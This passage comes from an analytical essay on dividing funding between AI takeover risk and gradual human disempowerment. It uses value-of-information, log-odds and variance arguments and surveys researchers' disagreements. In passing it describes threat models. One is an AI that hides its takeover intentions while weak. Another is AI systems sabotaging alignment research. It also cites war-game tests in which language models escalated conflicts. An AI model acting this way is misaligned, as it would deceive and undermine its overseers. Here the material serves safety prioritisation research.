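- **Growth.** Ord suggests that an hour spent building a movement early on could easily produce a hundred hours of later work.
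- **Work that must happen in sequence.** Builders can't start the tenth floor before the ninth, and deep research may have similar stages. Ord is least certain about this reason.

AI safety is an example of a field that grew from early work. MacAskill attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. He told 80,000 Hours that seeing how much the early work on misalignment achieved is one reason he now works on other neglected problems. Research on gradual disempowerment is now at a stage similar to that of misalignment research then.

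When Ord wrote, a survey of experts had put even odds on human-level AI by 2040, more than 25 years away. His advice to build a movement first and do specific research later made sense with that much time. A funder who thinks AI might transform the world within five years has less reason to fund work that takes ten years to produce results. His later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody can predict the date precisely, and that the field should choose its whole portfolio of work with that uncertainty in mind.

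Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, shows how an uncertain date can justify some specific research now. If a danger arrives late, many people will have worked on it by then, and one more project today adds little. If it arrives soon, only people who are working today can help, so each project counts for more. In the simpler of two models, the value of work aimed at the early case, relative to work aimed at the late case, is the product of three ratios:

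(probability of early arrival ÷ probability of late arrival) × (relevance of today's work if early ÷ relevance if late) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the values of three factors, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at the early case came out about three times as valuable, even though the early case was judged much less likely. In a second model, which assumes that early work attracts proportionally more work later, work aimed at the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable. Each median is based on only five to eight guesses, some of which differ by a factor of ten or more.

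The first model can also compare two versions of gradual disempowerment. Suppose a slow version that takes several decades is four times as likely as a fast one that is over within ten years, but will receive ten times as much work before the end. If today's work is equally relevant to both, it is worth 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, times as much against the fast version. Any work done now on accumulative risk should therefore mostly prepare for a fast decline. Waiting also works worst against that version.

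This reasoning supports Davidson's conclusion in one respect, because it favours work on whichever danger might arrive first, and a takeover could come before a gradual decline has finished, even a fast one.

### If later effort would probably succeed

Suppose that later effort, with AI's help, would prevent an accumulative catastrophe with probability 70% even if nobody prepared for it. Early work then counts only in the other 30% of cases, plus whatever it does to raise the 70%. Write q for the chance that later effort succeeds, and e for the chance that early work succeeds where later effort would have failed. Then

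chance of success = q + (1 − q) × e

A research programme with e = 2% adds 0.3 × 2%, or 0.6 percentage points. A programme that solves nothing now but raises q from 70% to 72% adds 2 points, more than three times as much. The prospect of strong help later therefore greatly reduces the value of trying to solve the problem now, but not the value of work that helps people solve it later.

Early work can raise the chance of later success, as it did with solar power. Panels are now so cheap that cutting emissions costs much less than it did in 2000. A government that waited could benefit from the lower price, but the price fell partly because Germany and other countries spent years subsidising panels when they were still expensive.

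The size of e depends on why later effort would fail. If the problem is too hard for millions of AI researchers, a few dozen people are unlikely to solve it first, and e is close to zero. But later effort might fail because voters have lost their bargaining power or a regime has made itself permanent. In that case, a law passed in 2027 could do what would be impossible in 2040, and e might be much higher than 2%.

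In the running example, later effort removes 70% of the accumulative risk. A planner who therefore multiplies the accumulative weight of 5 by the remaining 30% gets 1.5, and the best split moves from 80/20 to about 93/7. This is correct only if the 5% estimate excludes later efforts to prevent catastrophe, and most forecasts already include them. If the 5% includes them, the risk would be about 17% if nobody responded, and later effort brings it down to 5%. Reducing the 5% again would count the benefit of later effort twice.

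Later help also matters for decisive risk. Davidson expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment, so some of today's alignment research may prove unnecessary. If neither estimate allowed for later effort, and AI-assisted research would remove half of the decisive risk, the weights would be 10 and 1.5 and the split about 87/13. The planner should probably expect less help against decisive risk, though, because a takeover could come before the AI systems finish their research, or they might sabotage it.

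### Tasks that can't wait

The case for waiting is weakest for tasks that later work will depend on, and for tasks that people can do only while they still have power.

| Task | What would be lost by waiting |
|---|---|
| Record how much people decide in firms, government and culture | A baseline from before AI took over much of the work |
| Agree on triggers for action | The chance to choose them before anyone knows whose interests they would hurt |
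| Decide whose orders automated armies and officials must refuse | Protection against a power grab that comes before superintelligence |
| Protect budgets for prevention, and spread the ownership of capital | The bargaining power that voters have while the economy needs their work |
| Give officials and the public access to honest AI advice | Time to learn how to use it and when to trust it |
| Train a small number of specialists | Years of experience that nobody can acquire in an emergency |

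Davidson suggests a way to spread ownership. A government would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, but require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly returns. Households would then have an income that didn't depend on a new payment from the state each year. A later government could still seize the investments, but taking people's savings is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

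An early law can also do harm by making a mistake hard to reverse. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. For example, a rule on AI in the courts could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. An expiry date works if the rule's supporters will still have a majority then. It would be dangerous for a limit on a president's control of an automated army, because by then the president might be able to block its renewal.

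Much of the research agenda can wait. Detailed rules for professions that AI has hardly entered would probably be out of date before anyone needed them. Large simulations of AI societies will be more informative once the simulated agents resemble those that firms and governments will use. A full theory of how to keep a civilisation aligned with human interests is the clearest candidate for later AI-assisted work, because a mistaken start could misdirect research for years. A few people should still study it now, so that someone can judge the answers when AI proposes them.

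## What is it worth to learn more before committing?

A funder who can't tell whether work on accumulative risk is difficult or close to hopeless can pay to find out before choosing. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and it comes entirely from the chance that the answer will change the decision.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and must put it all into one area. Decisive-risk work would remove 10 units of risk. Accumulative-risk work would remove 30 units if it proves tractable, which the foundation thinks is 20% likely, and only 2 units if it doesn't. Its expected result is

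0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6

so the foundation chooses decisive-risk work. If it could learn the truth first, it would switch to accumulative-risk work in the one case in five where that work is tractable:

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

Perfect knowledge raises the expected result from 10 to 14, so it is worth 4 units.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a pilot project's result is correct 80% of the time, whether or not the work is tractable, and the foundation acts on that result.

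| Accumulative-risk work is | Pilot result | Probability | Area funded | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Promising | 16% | Accumulative | 30 |
| Tractable | Discouraging | 4% | Decisive | 10 |
| Not tractable | Promising | 16% | Accumulative | 2 |
| Not tractable | Discouraging | 64% | Decisive | 10 |

The average is 11.92 units, so the pilot is worth 1.92 units. Half the promising results are false positives, but the foundation should still act on them, because an even chance of 30 or 2 units averages 16. If the foundation pays for the pilot out of the same $10 million, and returns are constant within that sum, it can spend up to about $1.6 million on the pilot.

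A pilot's value depends heavily on its accuracy. Switching to accumulative-risk work gains 20 units if the work is tractable and loses 8 if it isn't. The work is probably not tractable, so there are more chances to switch by mistake than to switch correctly. A pilot that is right 90% of the time is worth 2.96 units. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a promising result, accumulative-risk work would average only 9.6 units, less than the 10 units from not switching.

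### When no answer would change the choice

Suppose accumulative-risk work would remove 9 units if tractable, instead of 30. Decisive-risk work removes 10, so it is the better choice whatever the pilot finds. The pilot is therefore worth nothing to this foundation's decision, even though it might settle an old dispute in political science.

The same study can be valuable to one funder and useless to another. With the original payoffs, a sceptic who thinks accumulative-risk work has only a 5% chance of being tractable would still choose decisive-risk work after a promising pilot, because the result would raise that chance only to about 17%. Information is worth most to a funder who is almost indifferent between the two kinds of work, which here means one who puts the chance at about 29%.

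In the running example, suppose accumulative-risk work has a 20% chance of being four times as tractable as decisive-risk work and an 80% chance of being a quarter as tractable. Its weight is then either 20 or 1.25, with an average of 5. If the field spends 95% of its money on decisive risk and 5% on accumulative risk, a small donor's next dollar does 0.21 units of good against decisive risk. Against accumulative risk, it does 4 units if the work is more tractable and 0.25 if it is less. The donor should give to accumulative-risk work either way, and gains nothing by waiting for a study of tractability.

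A planner who divides the whole $100 million does gain from learning which case is true, because the best split is 50/50 in the good case and 94/6 in the bad one. With logarithmic returns, the planner could pay up to about 12% of the budget for perfect knowledge and still benefit. The foundation that had to choose a single area could pay up to 29%. The knowledge is worth less to the planner because an 80/20 split is only moderately wrong in either case.

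### Studies that could move money

Before paying for a study, a funder can write down which results would change its grants. These are some possibilities for research that people have begun or proposed:

| Study | Input it informs | Result that favours accumulative-risk work | Result that favours decisive-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of human influence | Probability of accumulative catastrophe | People lose influence fastest where AI has replaced the most labour | Their influence holds steady there |
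| Simulated societies | Probability and tractability | Simulated people lose control, but a cheap rule prevents it | Honest AI advisers keep them in control without special rules |
| Historical language models | Probability, through better forecasts | A method that predicted the past well foresees a steep loss of influence | The same method foresees little change |
| Measures of AI research speed | Timing and relative probability | AI transforms the economy before it could overpower anyone | The abilities needed for a takeover improve fastest |
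| Small pilot grants | Tractability | A measure works outside the laboratory at a modest cost | People evade the measure as soon as it costs them something |

Several of these projects involve David Duvenaud. He told Wiblin in their interview that one of his co-authors, Deger Turan, was trying with others to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan runs Metaculus, a platform where people forecast future events. Duvenaud thinks the index will be very hard to define. To show that a group has lost influence, researchers have to say what the group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. A council may follow its residents' wishes because they can vote it out, or because its AI happened to recommend what they wanted. Researchers could tell the difference by checking whether policy followed when residents changed their minds.

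Metaculus already has experience with related questions. It runs a U.S. Democracy Threat Index with Bright Line Watch, a nonpartisan group of political scientists, and has offered $10,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts. The index covers concrete events such as contempt proceedings against officials who defy a court. Metaculus also forecasts the labour market. *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026) discusses a possible fall in overall employment by 2035, which differs strikingly from official American projections.

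Employment forecasts alone would do little to settle the split. Tom Davidson and Jan Kulveit both expect AI to take over most work but disagree about what happens next. An index would be far more useful if it showed whether governments start to neglect people whose work they no longer need.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests looking for an earlier sign. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these mixed teams are more efficient, but their work reflects systematically different values from the work of human-only teams, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. A funder could pay researchers now to compare mixed and human-only teams in law firms or newsrooms. Evidence that the mixed teams' values diverge and that they win more business would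 raise the probability of accumulative catastrophe. Divergence would matter much less if the mixed teams had no competitive advantage.

Simulated societies would let researchers test a rule before asking a country to adopt it. Language models can simulate the inhabitants of a village or a small economy in much finer detail than ordinary economic models can. Duvenaud hopes such simulations will show what keeps institutions stable and what drives cultural change, although he calls the present ones ridiculously oversimplified. If a rule works in one simulation, that may only reflect how the language models portray people. The result would deserve more weight if the same simulation had first reproduced real changes, such as the spread of trade unions. Without that check, the simulation's accuracy could easily be below the roughly 62% at which the foundation's pilot starts to have any value.

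### Forecasting the past

Wiblin objected that nobody fully understands why today's governments take the form they do, let alone what forms they will take once AI has changed the basic conditions. Duvenaud's response is to test forecasting methods on history. Researchers train a language model only on text from before a chosen date, ask it about later decades, and adjust the method until the answers improve. They then use the same method with a current model to forecast the next decade. The forecasts can be newspaper headlines or a future leader's Wikipedia page, so nobody has to decide in advance which statistic will matter.

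Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a first version in *Introducing talkie*. Their model has 13 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured the probability it assigned to each description. The probability fell for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

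*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a smaller model and 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text were more surprised by events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat across the centuries.

These tests show that the models have less information about the years after their cutoffs. They don't yet show that the models can forecast those years, because a model with no information about 1960 would also assign low probabilities to that year's events. A better test would pair each real event with a plausible one that never happened and check whether the model gives the real one a higher probability.

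Leaks from later years are another problem. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books often come with modern introductions or wrong dates, and Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. A leak makes a forecasting method look more accurate than it is. A funder who thought a method was right 80% of the time, when it was right only 60% of the time, would pay for worthless information and then lose more by acting on it.

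Luo and colleagues filter their text strictly and build their model's training answers from the vocabulary of old documents. Their model scores 43% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 56% for talkie and 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Talkie is larger and has more training text, so stricter filtering may explain only part of the gap between the two. A weak model's bad forecasts wouldn't show that history is unpredictable. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models, partly to see how forecasting improves with size and how quickly it gets worse for more distant years.

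Even a forecasting method with an excellent record on the twentieth century might be unreliable for the forecasts that matter most here, because no economy stopped needing human workers between 1930 and 2025. The method could predict the usual outcomes of wars, elections and inventions in that period and still fail in a world where governments no longer depend on people. Its record would justify more trust in its forecasts for the first years of automation than in those for the end of that process.

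### Faster research and small grants

METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up is a reason to prefer projects that finish quickly. It would justify moving money between the two risks only if researchers could also show which AI abilities are improving fastest. If AI got better at hacking and deception much faster than at running firms, decisive risk would deserve a larger share of the money, and if the opposite were true, accumulative risk would.

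Small grants can test tractability more directly. A foundation could pay a city to have officials approve or reject its AI's planning recommendations for two years, while researchers secretly insert errors into some of them. Half the officials would also make a few decisions each week without AI. If the officials who had this practice still caught most of the errors at the end of the two years and the others didn't, a rule requiring both human approval and regular practice would look tractable. If both groups approved nearly everything, the foundation would have good reason to stop funding work on such rules.

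Funders can also learn from the proposals that narrowly miss funding. If the best 50 proposals that Britain's AI Security Institute rejected for its resilience grants were almost as good as the 20 winners, returns diminish slowly, and a large funder could spend far more here before funding other work. If quality fell sharply after the first 20, the field may need trained people more than another large budget.

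### Does a young field deserve extra effort?

In *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell (2017) argues that altruists often underrate what they would learn by trying something new. She compares two coins. One has come up heads about half the time in a million tosses. The other has never been tossed and could be biased either way. Your estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss should be 50% for both, but five heads in a row should change it only for the untested coin. Askell calls such an easily changed credence low in resilience.

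In Askell's main example, two well-tested drugs each give patients five more years of life on average. A new drug has an even chance of giving two years or ten, so its average is six, and doctors who care about the average already prescribe it. A $5,000 trial would show which it gives. If the answer is two, doctors go back to an old drug and each later patient gains three years. The trial therefore adds 1.5 expected years per patient. Askell says it is worth running if there are more than 2,000 patients, but on her figures about 200 would be enough. Treatments cost $100 each, so the $5,000 could instead buy 50 of them, which would add an expected 300 years of life. The trial adds the same expected total across 200 patients.

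Askell concludes that if two options have the same expected direct value, a donor should usually favour the one with less evidence behind it. She names three conditions that make exploring especially worthwhile: the direct value is very uncertain, people can use the answer many times, and getting the information takes few resources and causes little delay. Work on gradual disempowerment arguably meets all three. 80,000 Hours guesses that more research to understand the problem is the best way to help, and some useful projects need only a student's time.

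According to 80,000 Hours, exploring more areas is also worth more when more people can act on the findings. If ten foundations each have $10 million and face the original choice, a published pilot is worth 1.92 units to each of them, or 19.2 in total. None of them should pay $5 million for it alone, but all ten should be willing to split the cost at $500,000 each. The pilot's total value would be lower if returns fell as all ten moved into a small field.

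Each foundation would still prefer the others to pay. A funder with a large share of the field's money has less reason to wait for them, since it will use the answer most. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, helped pay for talkie, along with Anthropic.

This argument supports small experiments in a young field much better than it supports large programmes, because a pilot can often answer the question for less money. *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, a book chapter by Askell (2019), makes the same case for options with equal expected value, but acknowledges that a sceptic may need strong evidence before expecting a new intervention to do much good. In the foundation's example, putting the whole $10 million into accumulative-risk work would yield 7.6 expected units instead of 10, a loss of 2.4 unless what the foundation learned was worth more than that.

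The value of further experiments also falls quickly. A second, independent pilot with the same accuracy would add only 0.38 units. If the two disagreed, the foundation would be back at its original 20% and would choose decisive-risk work.

New evidence can also easily change beliefs about decisive risk. A reliable test for hidden goals could greatly raise or lower the estimated probability of a takeover, and a funder should value that information by the same rule. Studying a problem can lower its priority. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that AI-enabled power grabs might look less pressing once more people had studied them. That would be useful, because those people could then work on something else.

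### Data that comes late, and danger without warning

A foundation can learn about a gradual danger by watching it develop, but the evidence may come too late to use. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that small losses of human control over weapons might go undetected until people had already given up their authority. They suggest that studies that follow the same systems over time might reveal the trend earlier. If a study's results have an even chance of coming too late to change anything, the study's expected value falls by half.

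Averages can also hide the decisions that matter most. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. His decision would hardly have changed a yearly count of how often officers overruled their computers. An index of human influence would need to measure whether someone in Petrov's position could still refuse, as well as how often people refuse in ordinary cases.

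A sudden danger may give no useful data until it happens. A system that intended to take over would have reason to behave well while it was too weak to win, so a year without incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. Researchers have to create evidence through tests and simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one set of experiments escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Researchers could find this dangerous tendency without waiting for a real war, but the experiments couldn't show when it would appear.

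This difference affects how a funder should interpret good news. Suppose a funder starts with the probabilities of 20% and 5%, and five years then pass with no takeover attempt and no measured loss of human influence. There is a 90% chance of five such years if a decisive catastrophe is on its way, and they are certain if it isn't, so the probability of a decisive catastrophe falls only to about 18%.

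For accumulative risk, the result depends on how early the index would detect a decline. Suppose its figures would stay steady 95% of the time if no catastrophe were coming.

| Chance of steady figures if an accumulative catastrophe is coming | Its probability after five steady years | Best split between decisive and accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, because the signs appear early | 2.2% | 89/11 |
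| 85%, because the signs appear late | 4.5% | 80/20 |

Five steady years in the index are a good reason to move money towards decisive risk if the index would detect a decline early, but the funder should hardly change anything if it would detect one only late. Researchers could estimate the delay by applying the index to countries that discovered oil and came to need their citizens' taxes less, and counting the years before it fell.

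## Is the disagreement about probabilities or about tractability?

Two funders can read the same studies and recommend very different splits of effort. In the planner's model, they may disagree about how likely each catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or how much safety work can do to prevent it (its tractability). When these estimates vary across their widest plausible ranges, tractability accounts for most of the difference. But public debate about gradual disempowerment is mainly about its probability, and hardly any participants have estimated tractability numerically.

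### Adding up the logarithms

With logarithmic returns, the best ratio of decisive-risk spending to accumulative-risk spending is the product of three other ratios, which compare the two risks' probabilities (P), stakes (S) and tractabilities (T):

D/A = P × S × T

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(D/A) = log P + log S + log T

Doubling the probability ratio therefore has the same effect on the split as doubling either of the other two ratios. The input that matters most is the one on which reasonable estimates differ by the largest factor.

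The running example uses a probability ratio of 4 to 1. Suppose that ratio could lie anywhere from about 1.3 to 12.6, a tenfold range around 4, and the tractability ratio anywhere from 0.1 to 10, a hundredfold range.

| What varies | Lowest decisive share | Highest decisive share |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 56% | 93% |
| Tractability only | 29% | 98% |
| Both | 11% | 99% |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much each input contributes. A quantity equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval has a variance of the interval's width squared, divided by 12. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold range is 1 unit wide and a hundredfold range is 2, so their variances are 1/12 and 4/12. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total is 5/12. Tractability, which has the hundredfold range, accounts for 80% of it. If both ranges were tenfold, each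 input would account for half.

Stakes can vary widely too. David Duvenaud's probability of doom would fall by a factor of about ten if he valued a future that belonged to humanity's replacements. If stakes also vary tenfold, tractability accounts for 67% of the variance, and probability and stakes for about 17% each.

These percentages don't depend on how fast returns diminish, because dividing every term by η leaves their relative sizes unchanged. But η affects how much money is in dispute. At η = 2, uncertainty about tractability puts the decisive share anywhere from 39% to 86%, compared with 29% to 98% under logarithmic returns.

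### How well supported are the ranges?

There is little evidence for these ranges. Paul Christiano's estimates imply a probability ratio of about 1.5:1, and the example based on Tom Davidson's guess implies 2.5:1, so a tenfold range may be too wide. But the Delphi survey is compatible with anything from about 5:1 to 1:5, a 25-fold range.

The hundredfold range for tractability comes from Thomas Kwa's argument about problems in general. The record of AI safety research suggested a narrower range for these two risks, with work on accumulative risk two to ten times less tractable than work on sudden catastrophe.

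| Range of the probability ratio | Range of the tractability ratio | Tractability's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Hundredfold | 80% |
| 25-fold | Hundredfold | 67% |
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 50% |
| Tenfold | Fivefold | 33% |

So the 80% figure depends on one pair of assumptions, and someone who prefers those in the last row should conclude that probability matters more. A wide range for tractability may also reflect uncertainty that funders share, rather than disagreement between them. If every funder thinks tractability could fall anywhere within the same factor-of-100 range, studying it would help them more than debating it.

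The calculation also assumes probability and tractability are independent, but a belief about competition affects both. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power. Anyone who thinks competition drives that cycle will expect gradual disempowerment to be likely and most measures against it to fail. Suppose strong competition makes the catastrophe five times as likely and work to prevent it one-fifth as effective. The two changes cancel, so a planner who becomes convinced that competition is strong has no reason to change how effort is divided.

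For a small donor, the return on the next dollar also depends on how much others already spend. The narrow and broad counts of accumulative-risk work differed by a factor of 1,000, or 3 units on the logarithmic scale. With a tenfold range for probability and a hundredfold range for tractability, the count would account for 64% of the variance, tractability for 29% and probability for 7%. This exaggerates the count's importance, because a donor who uses the narrow count should also lower their estimate of tractability. Still, two donors who seem to disagree about the danger may differ only in which organisations they counted.

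Neglect is also part of the reason 80,000 Hours might rank AI-enabled power grabs above AI takeover. It adds that power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the other issues on its list. Better probability estimates would help with that comparison, and so would a better understanding of how much the problems overlap.

### When a view about probability changes tractability

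Tractability, the share of a risk that extra effort removes, may itself depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

An extra week of revision makes the most difference to a student on the borderline between passing and failing. A student who is almost certain to pass would probably have passed anyway, and one far below the pass mark will probably still fail. Preventing a catastrophe may be similar if success requires research or institutions to reach some unknown standard. In a simple version of this idea, a given amount of work always cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion. For a small cut,

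reduction in probability ≈ p × (1 − p) × proportional cut in the odds

where p is the probability of catastrophe. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%. The next table shows what happens when work cuts the odds by a tenth.

| Probability before | Probability after | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.48 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 2.6 | 5.3% |
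| 95% | 94.5% | 0.53 | 0.55% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% disagree about its probability by a factor of 19. But if they agree that a project would cut the odds by a tenth, they also nearly agree about how many percentage points it would remove. Because the planner defines tractability as the share of the risk removed, the pessimist considers the work about 17 times less tractable, even though both expect the researchers to accomplish the same things.

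People with very different probabilities may therefore find it easier to compare projects by their effect on the odds. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the logarithm of the odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 50% to 54% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only about 1.2, but a rise from 95% to 99% multiplies them by about five.

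This also changes the arithmetic of surviving both dangers. If effort cuts either risk by the same proportion, the planner should weight the two risks by their odds. If effort instead cuts the odds of either risk by the same proportion s, the gains in the probability of survival are

- decisive-risk work: d × (1 − d) × (1 − a) × s
- accumulative-risk work: a × (1 − a) × (1 − d) × s

Dividing one by the other leaves d/a, so effort should be split in proportion to the two probabilities. For the pessimist who put decisive risk at 50% and accumulative risk at 80%, the recommended decisive share rises from 20% back to 38%. This increase comes entirely from changing the assumption about how effort reduces risk, since both probabilities stay the same.

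The same assumption affects the original question. Suppose people agree about accumulative risk, but their estimates of takeover risk range from 10% to 90%. If the planner uses probabilities as weights, the estimates differ by a factor of 9, and a hundredfold range in tractability still accounts for about 81% of the variance. If the planner uses odds, the estimates differ by a factor of 81, and tractability accounts for only about 52%.

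A high probability of catastrophe isn't enough to justify spending to prevent it. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* imagines a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises to save everyone from hell. God's coin gives everyone a 50% chance of going there, but your decision should depend on the chance that giving up your wallet would save them, which is tiny. Similarly, an 80% probability of gradual disempowerment supports a grant only if the grant has a reasonable chance of preventing it.

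### When a credence is close to zero

Probability alone decides the split if a planner thinks one of the catastrophes is almost impossible. Suppose the planner puts decisive risk at 20% and accumulative risk at 0.01%, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Even if accumulative-risk work were 100 times as tractable, it should receive less than 5% of the budget. If the planner gives a risk a probability of exactly zero, no estimate of tractability can justify spending on it.

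Stakes can have the same effect. A person who would be just as happy with a future run by AI sees little loss in gradual disempowerment, so evidence that it is both likely and easy to prevent shouldn't change their grants.

Few participants in the debate are so dismissive of the gradual danger, and even Davidson's guess leaves it well above zero. David Krueger still objected, in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that Davidson had set the bar too high by asking whether the danger was as plausible as takeover or an AI-assisted coup. Krueger thought Davidson should ask whether it was plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his text in response. A planner needs to ask both questions, because the danger's absolute plausibility determines whether it deserves any money, and the comparison with other dangers determines how much.

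*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that knowing where the probability of an AI catastrophe lies between 1% and 99% would hardly change priorities. Even at 1%, AI would be the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes seem less likely. The argument works reasonably well for choosing between AI and other causes, but not for choosing between two AI risks. If decisive risk stays at 20% while accumulative risk rises from 1% to 99%, the best share of effort for decisive risk falls from 95% to 17%.

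### What Duvenaud says about dividing effort

Duvenaud has worked on both dangers, and people have asked him how to divide effort between them. The reader who drew the 1990 analogy also wanted a rough fraction for each, but Duvenaud didn't give one. He said that takeover work is underfunded and that work on gradual disempowerment is less ready to expand. He also gave two reasons why the question might not matter much.

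One is that the two problems may require different skills, which his own career partly supports. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he called himself an amateur in the subjects that gradual disempowerment involves, and said he hoped sociologists, historians and economists would feel provoked into doing better. Donors still have to divide their money between the two problems, so the question matters for budgets.

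His other reason is that gradual disempowerment may be part of the alignment problem, or an extension of it, because AI systems that faithfully serve a person or an organisation would at some point start working on the problem for them. This would be a strong reason to fund alignment first, but it is in tension with Duvenaud's main argument that competition could disempower people even if every AI system followed instructions. Faithful AI systems might work on the problem and still fail if each system's owner wanted to win the competition.

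He went further in the interview, saying that ordinary research on loss of control is "massively underinvested in" and that the question of how to align a whole civilisation is even more underinvested in, in relative terms. But he added that progress on that question is far harder, and that it is in one sense less neglected because nobody opposes better institutions. He thinks people do neglect designing institutions with the help of language models, and designing them on the assumption that the choice is between a good future and none.

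According to these remarks, accumulative-risk work is more neglected but less tractable than decisive-risk work, so the answer depends on how much less tractable it is. With the planner's weights and the narrow count, accumulative-risk work remains the better use of the next dollar unless decisive-risk work is more than 25 times as tractable. Duvenaud hasn't given a number, so his remarks can be used to argue for more funding for either risk.

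His two claims may also refer to different quantities. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about a risk. Person A thinks each additional worker is ten times as useful as person B does, but B probably thinks humanity should invest about 10,000 times as much, because A expects a few extra people to do nearly all the useful work.

Someone can want more people working on a problem because they expect each person to achieve less. Suppose A thinks 100 people could finish a job, each solving 1% of it, and B thinks it would take 1,000, each solving 0.1%. If the job is worth finishing in either case, B wants ten times as many people but expects each to achieve a tenth as much. Duvenaud could likewise think that civilisational alignment should eventually receive enormous effort and that the next researcher will accomplish little. In the logarithmic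 model, problems are never finished and a less tractable one always gets a smaller share of effort, so the model doesn't allow for this combination of views.

Duvenaud offers a little evidence that early work isn't hopeless. In 2025 he helped organise a conference on whether any stable arrangement after artificial general intelligence arrives would be good for people. A political science student argued there that competition between states limits how much they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant had applied with a rebuttal, a game-theory model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted that somebody had taken a position clear enough for others to dispute.

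Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, agreed to speak at the conference before he had a topic, then came up with a concrete proposal to fill the internet with good examples of AI doing valuable work ethically, so that models later trained on internet text would behave better by default. Duvenaud doesn't think this would fully solve anything, but he takes it as a sign that people can make progress if someone gets them to think hard about the subject. The conference suggests that first ideas are easy to come up with, but it gives much less evidence about whether any of them would lower the risk.

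### Which input would bring people together?

For any two people, it is possible to ask which single input, if one of them changed it, would remove most of the disagreement.

Davidson and Duvenaud disagree about how likely a late response is to work. Davidson's case for concentrating on takeover and coups depends on probability and timing, but the low probability he gives to gradual catastrophe already reflects his optimism about how well people will coordinate later. Duvenaud wants much better forecasting, government and coordination before it becomes obvious that human judgement adds nothing and people lose their power in practice.

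Suppose Davidson thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe without late effort, and that late effort would prevent it nine times out of ten. His overall probability of catastrophe is then 1%. If he thought late effort would work only half the time, that probability would be 5%. The probability would change because his view of the tractability of later work had changed.

Davidson and Krueger seemed at first to disagree about feedback between the economy, culture and the state. Krueger thought Davidson had ignored how losses in one could cause losses in the others. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't keep one another healthy, given that they start out healthy. He then accepted that ordinary economic competition would push culture towards handing control to AI even if people kept their wealth, which left the question of whether that AI would represent human interests. Krueger said his real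 objection was that he expects a large alignment tax, so they disagree about how large that tax will be. Researchers can partly measure it by comparing how well the same model performs with and without its safeguards.

Davidson and Jan Kulveit disagree about whether leaders could redirect a government's AI, and they would still disagree if the alignment tax were zero. They differ about the probability that people with formal authority can still exercise that authority. Evidence from ministries and large companies that already rely on AI could bring them closer, particularly if it showed what happens when a minister or chief executive overrules the system.

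Duvenaud and Zvi Mowshowitz disagree mostly about tractability. Both expect gradual disempowerment by default, but Duvenaud is more hopeful that researchers can make some progress against it. If a measure preserved people's influence in one competitive industry for several years, Mowshowitz would move closer to Duvenaud's view without either of them changing his estimate of the danger.

Kulveit and Ryan Greenblatt also disagree about tractability when they discuss giving every person a loyal AI representative. In Kulveit's example, AI doubles what people can do and multiplies what corporations and states can do by ten. If it multiplied what corporations and states can do by three or less, people would keep at least half of the power. Kulveit and Greenblatt could therefore narrow their disagreement by estimating how much more AI helps corporations and states than it helps individuals.

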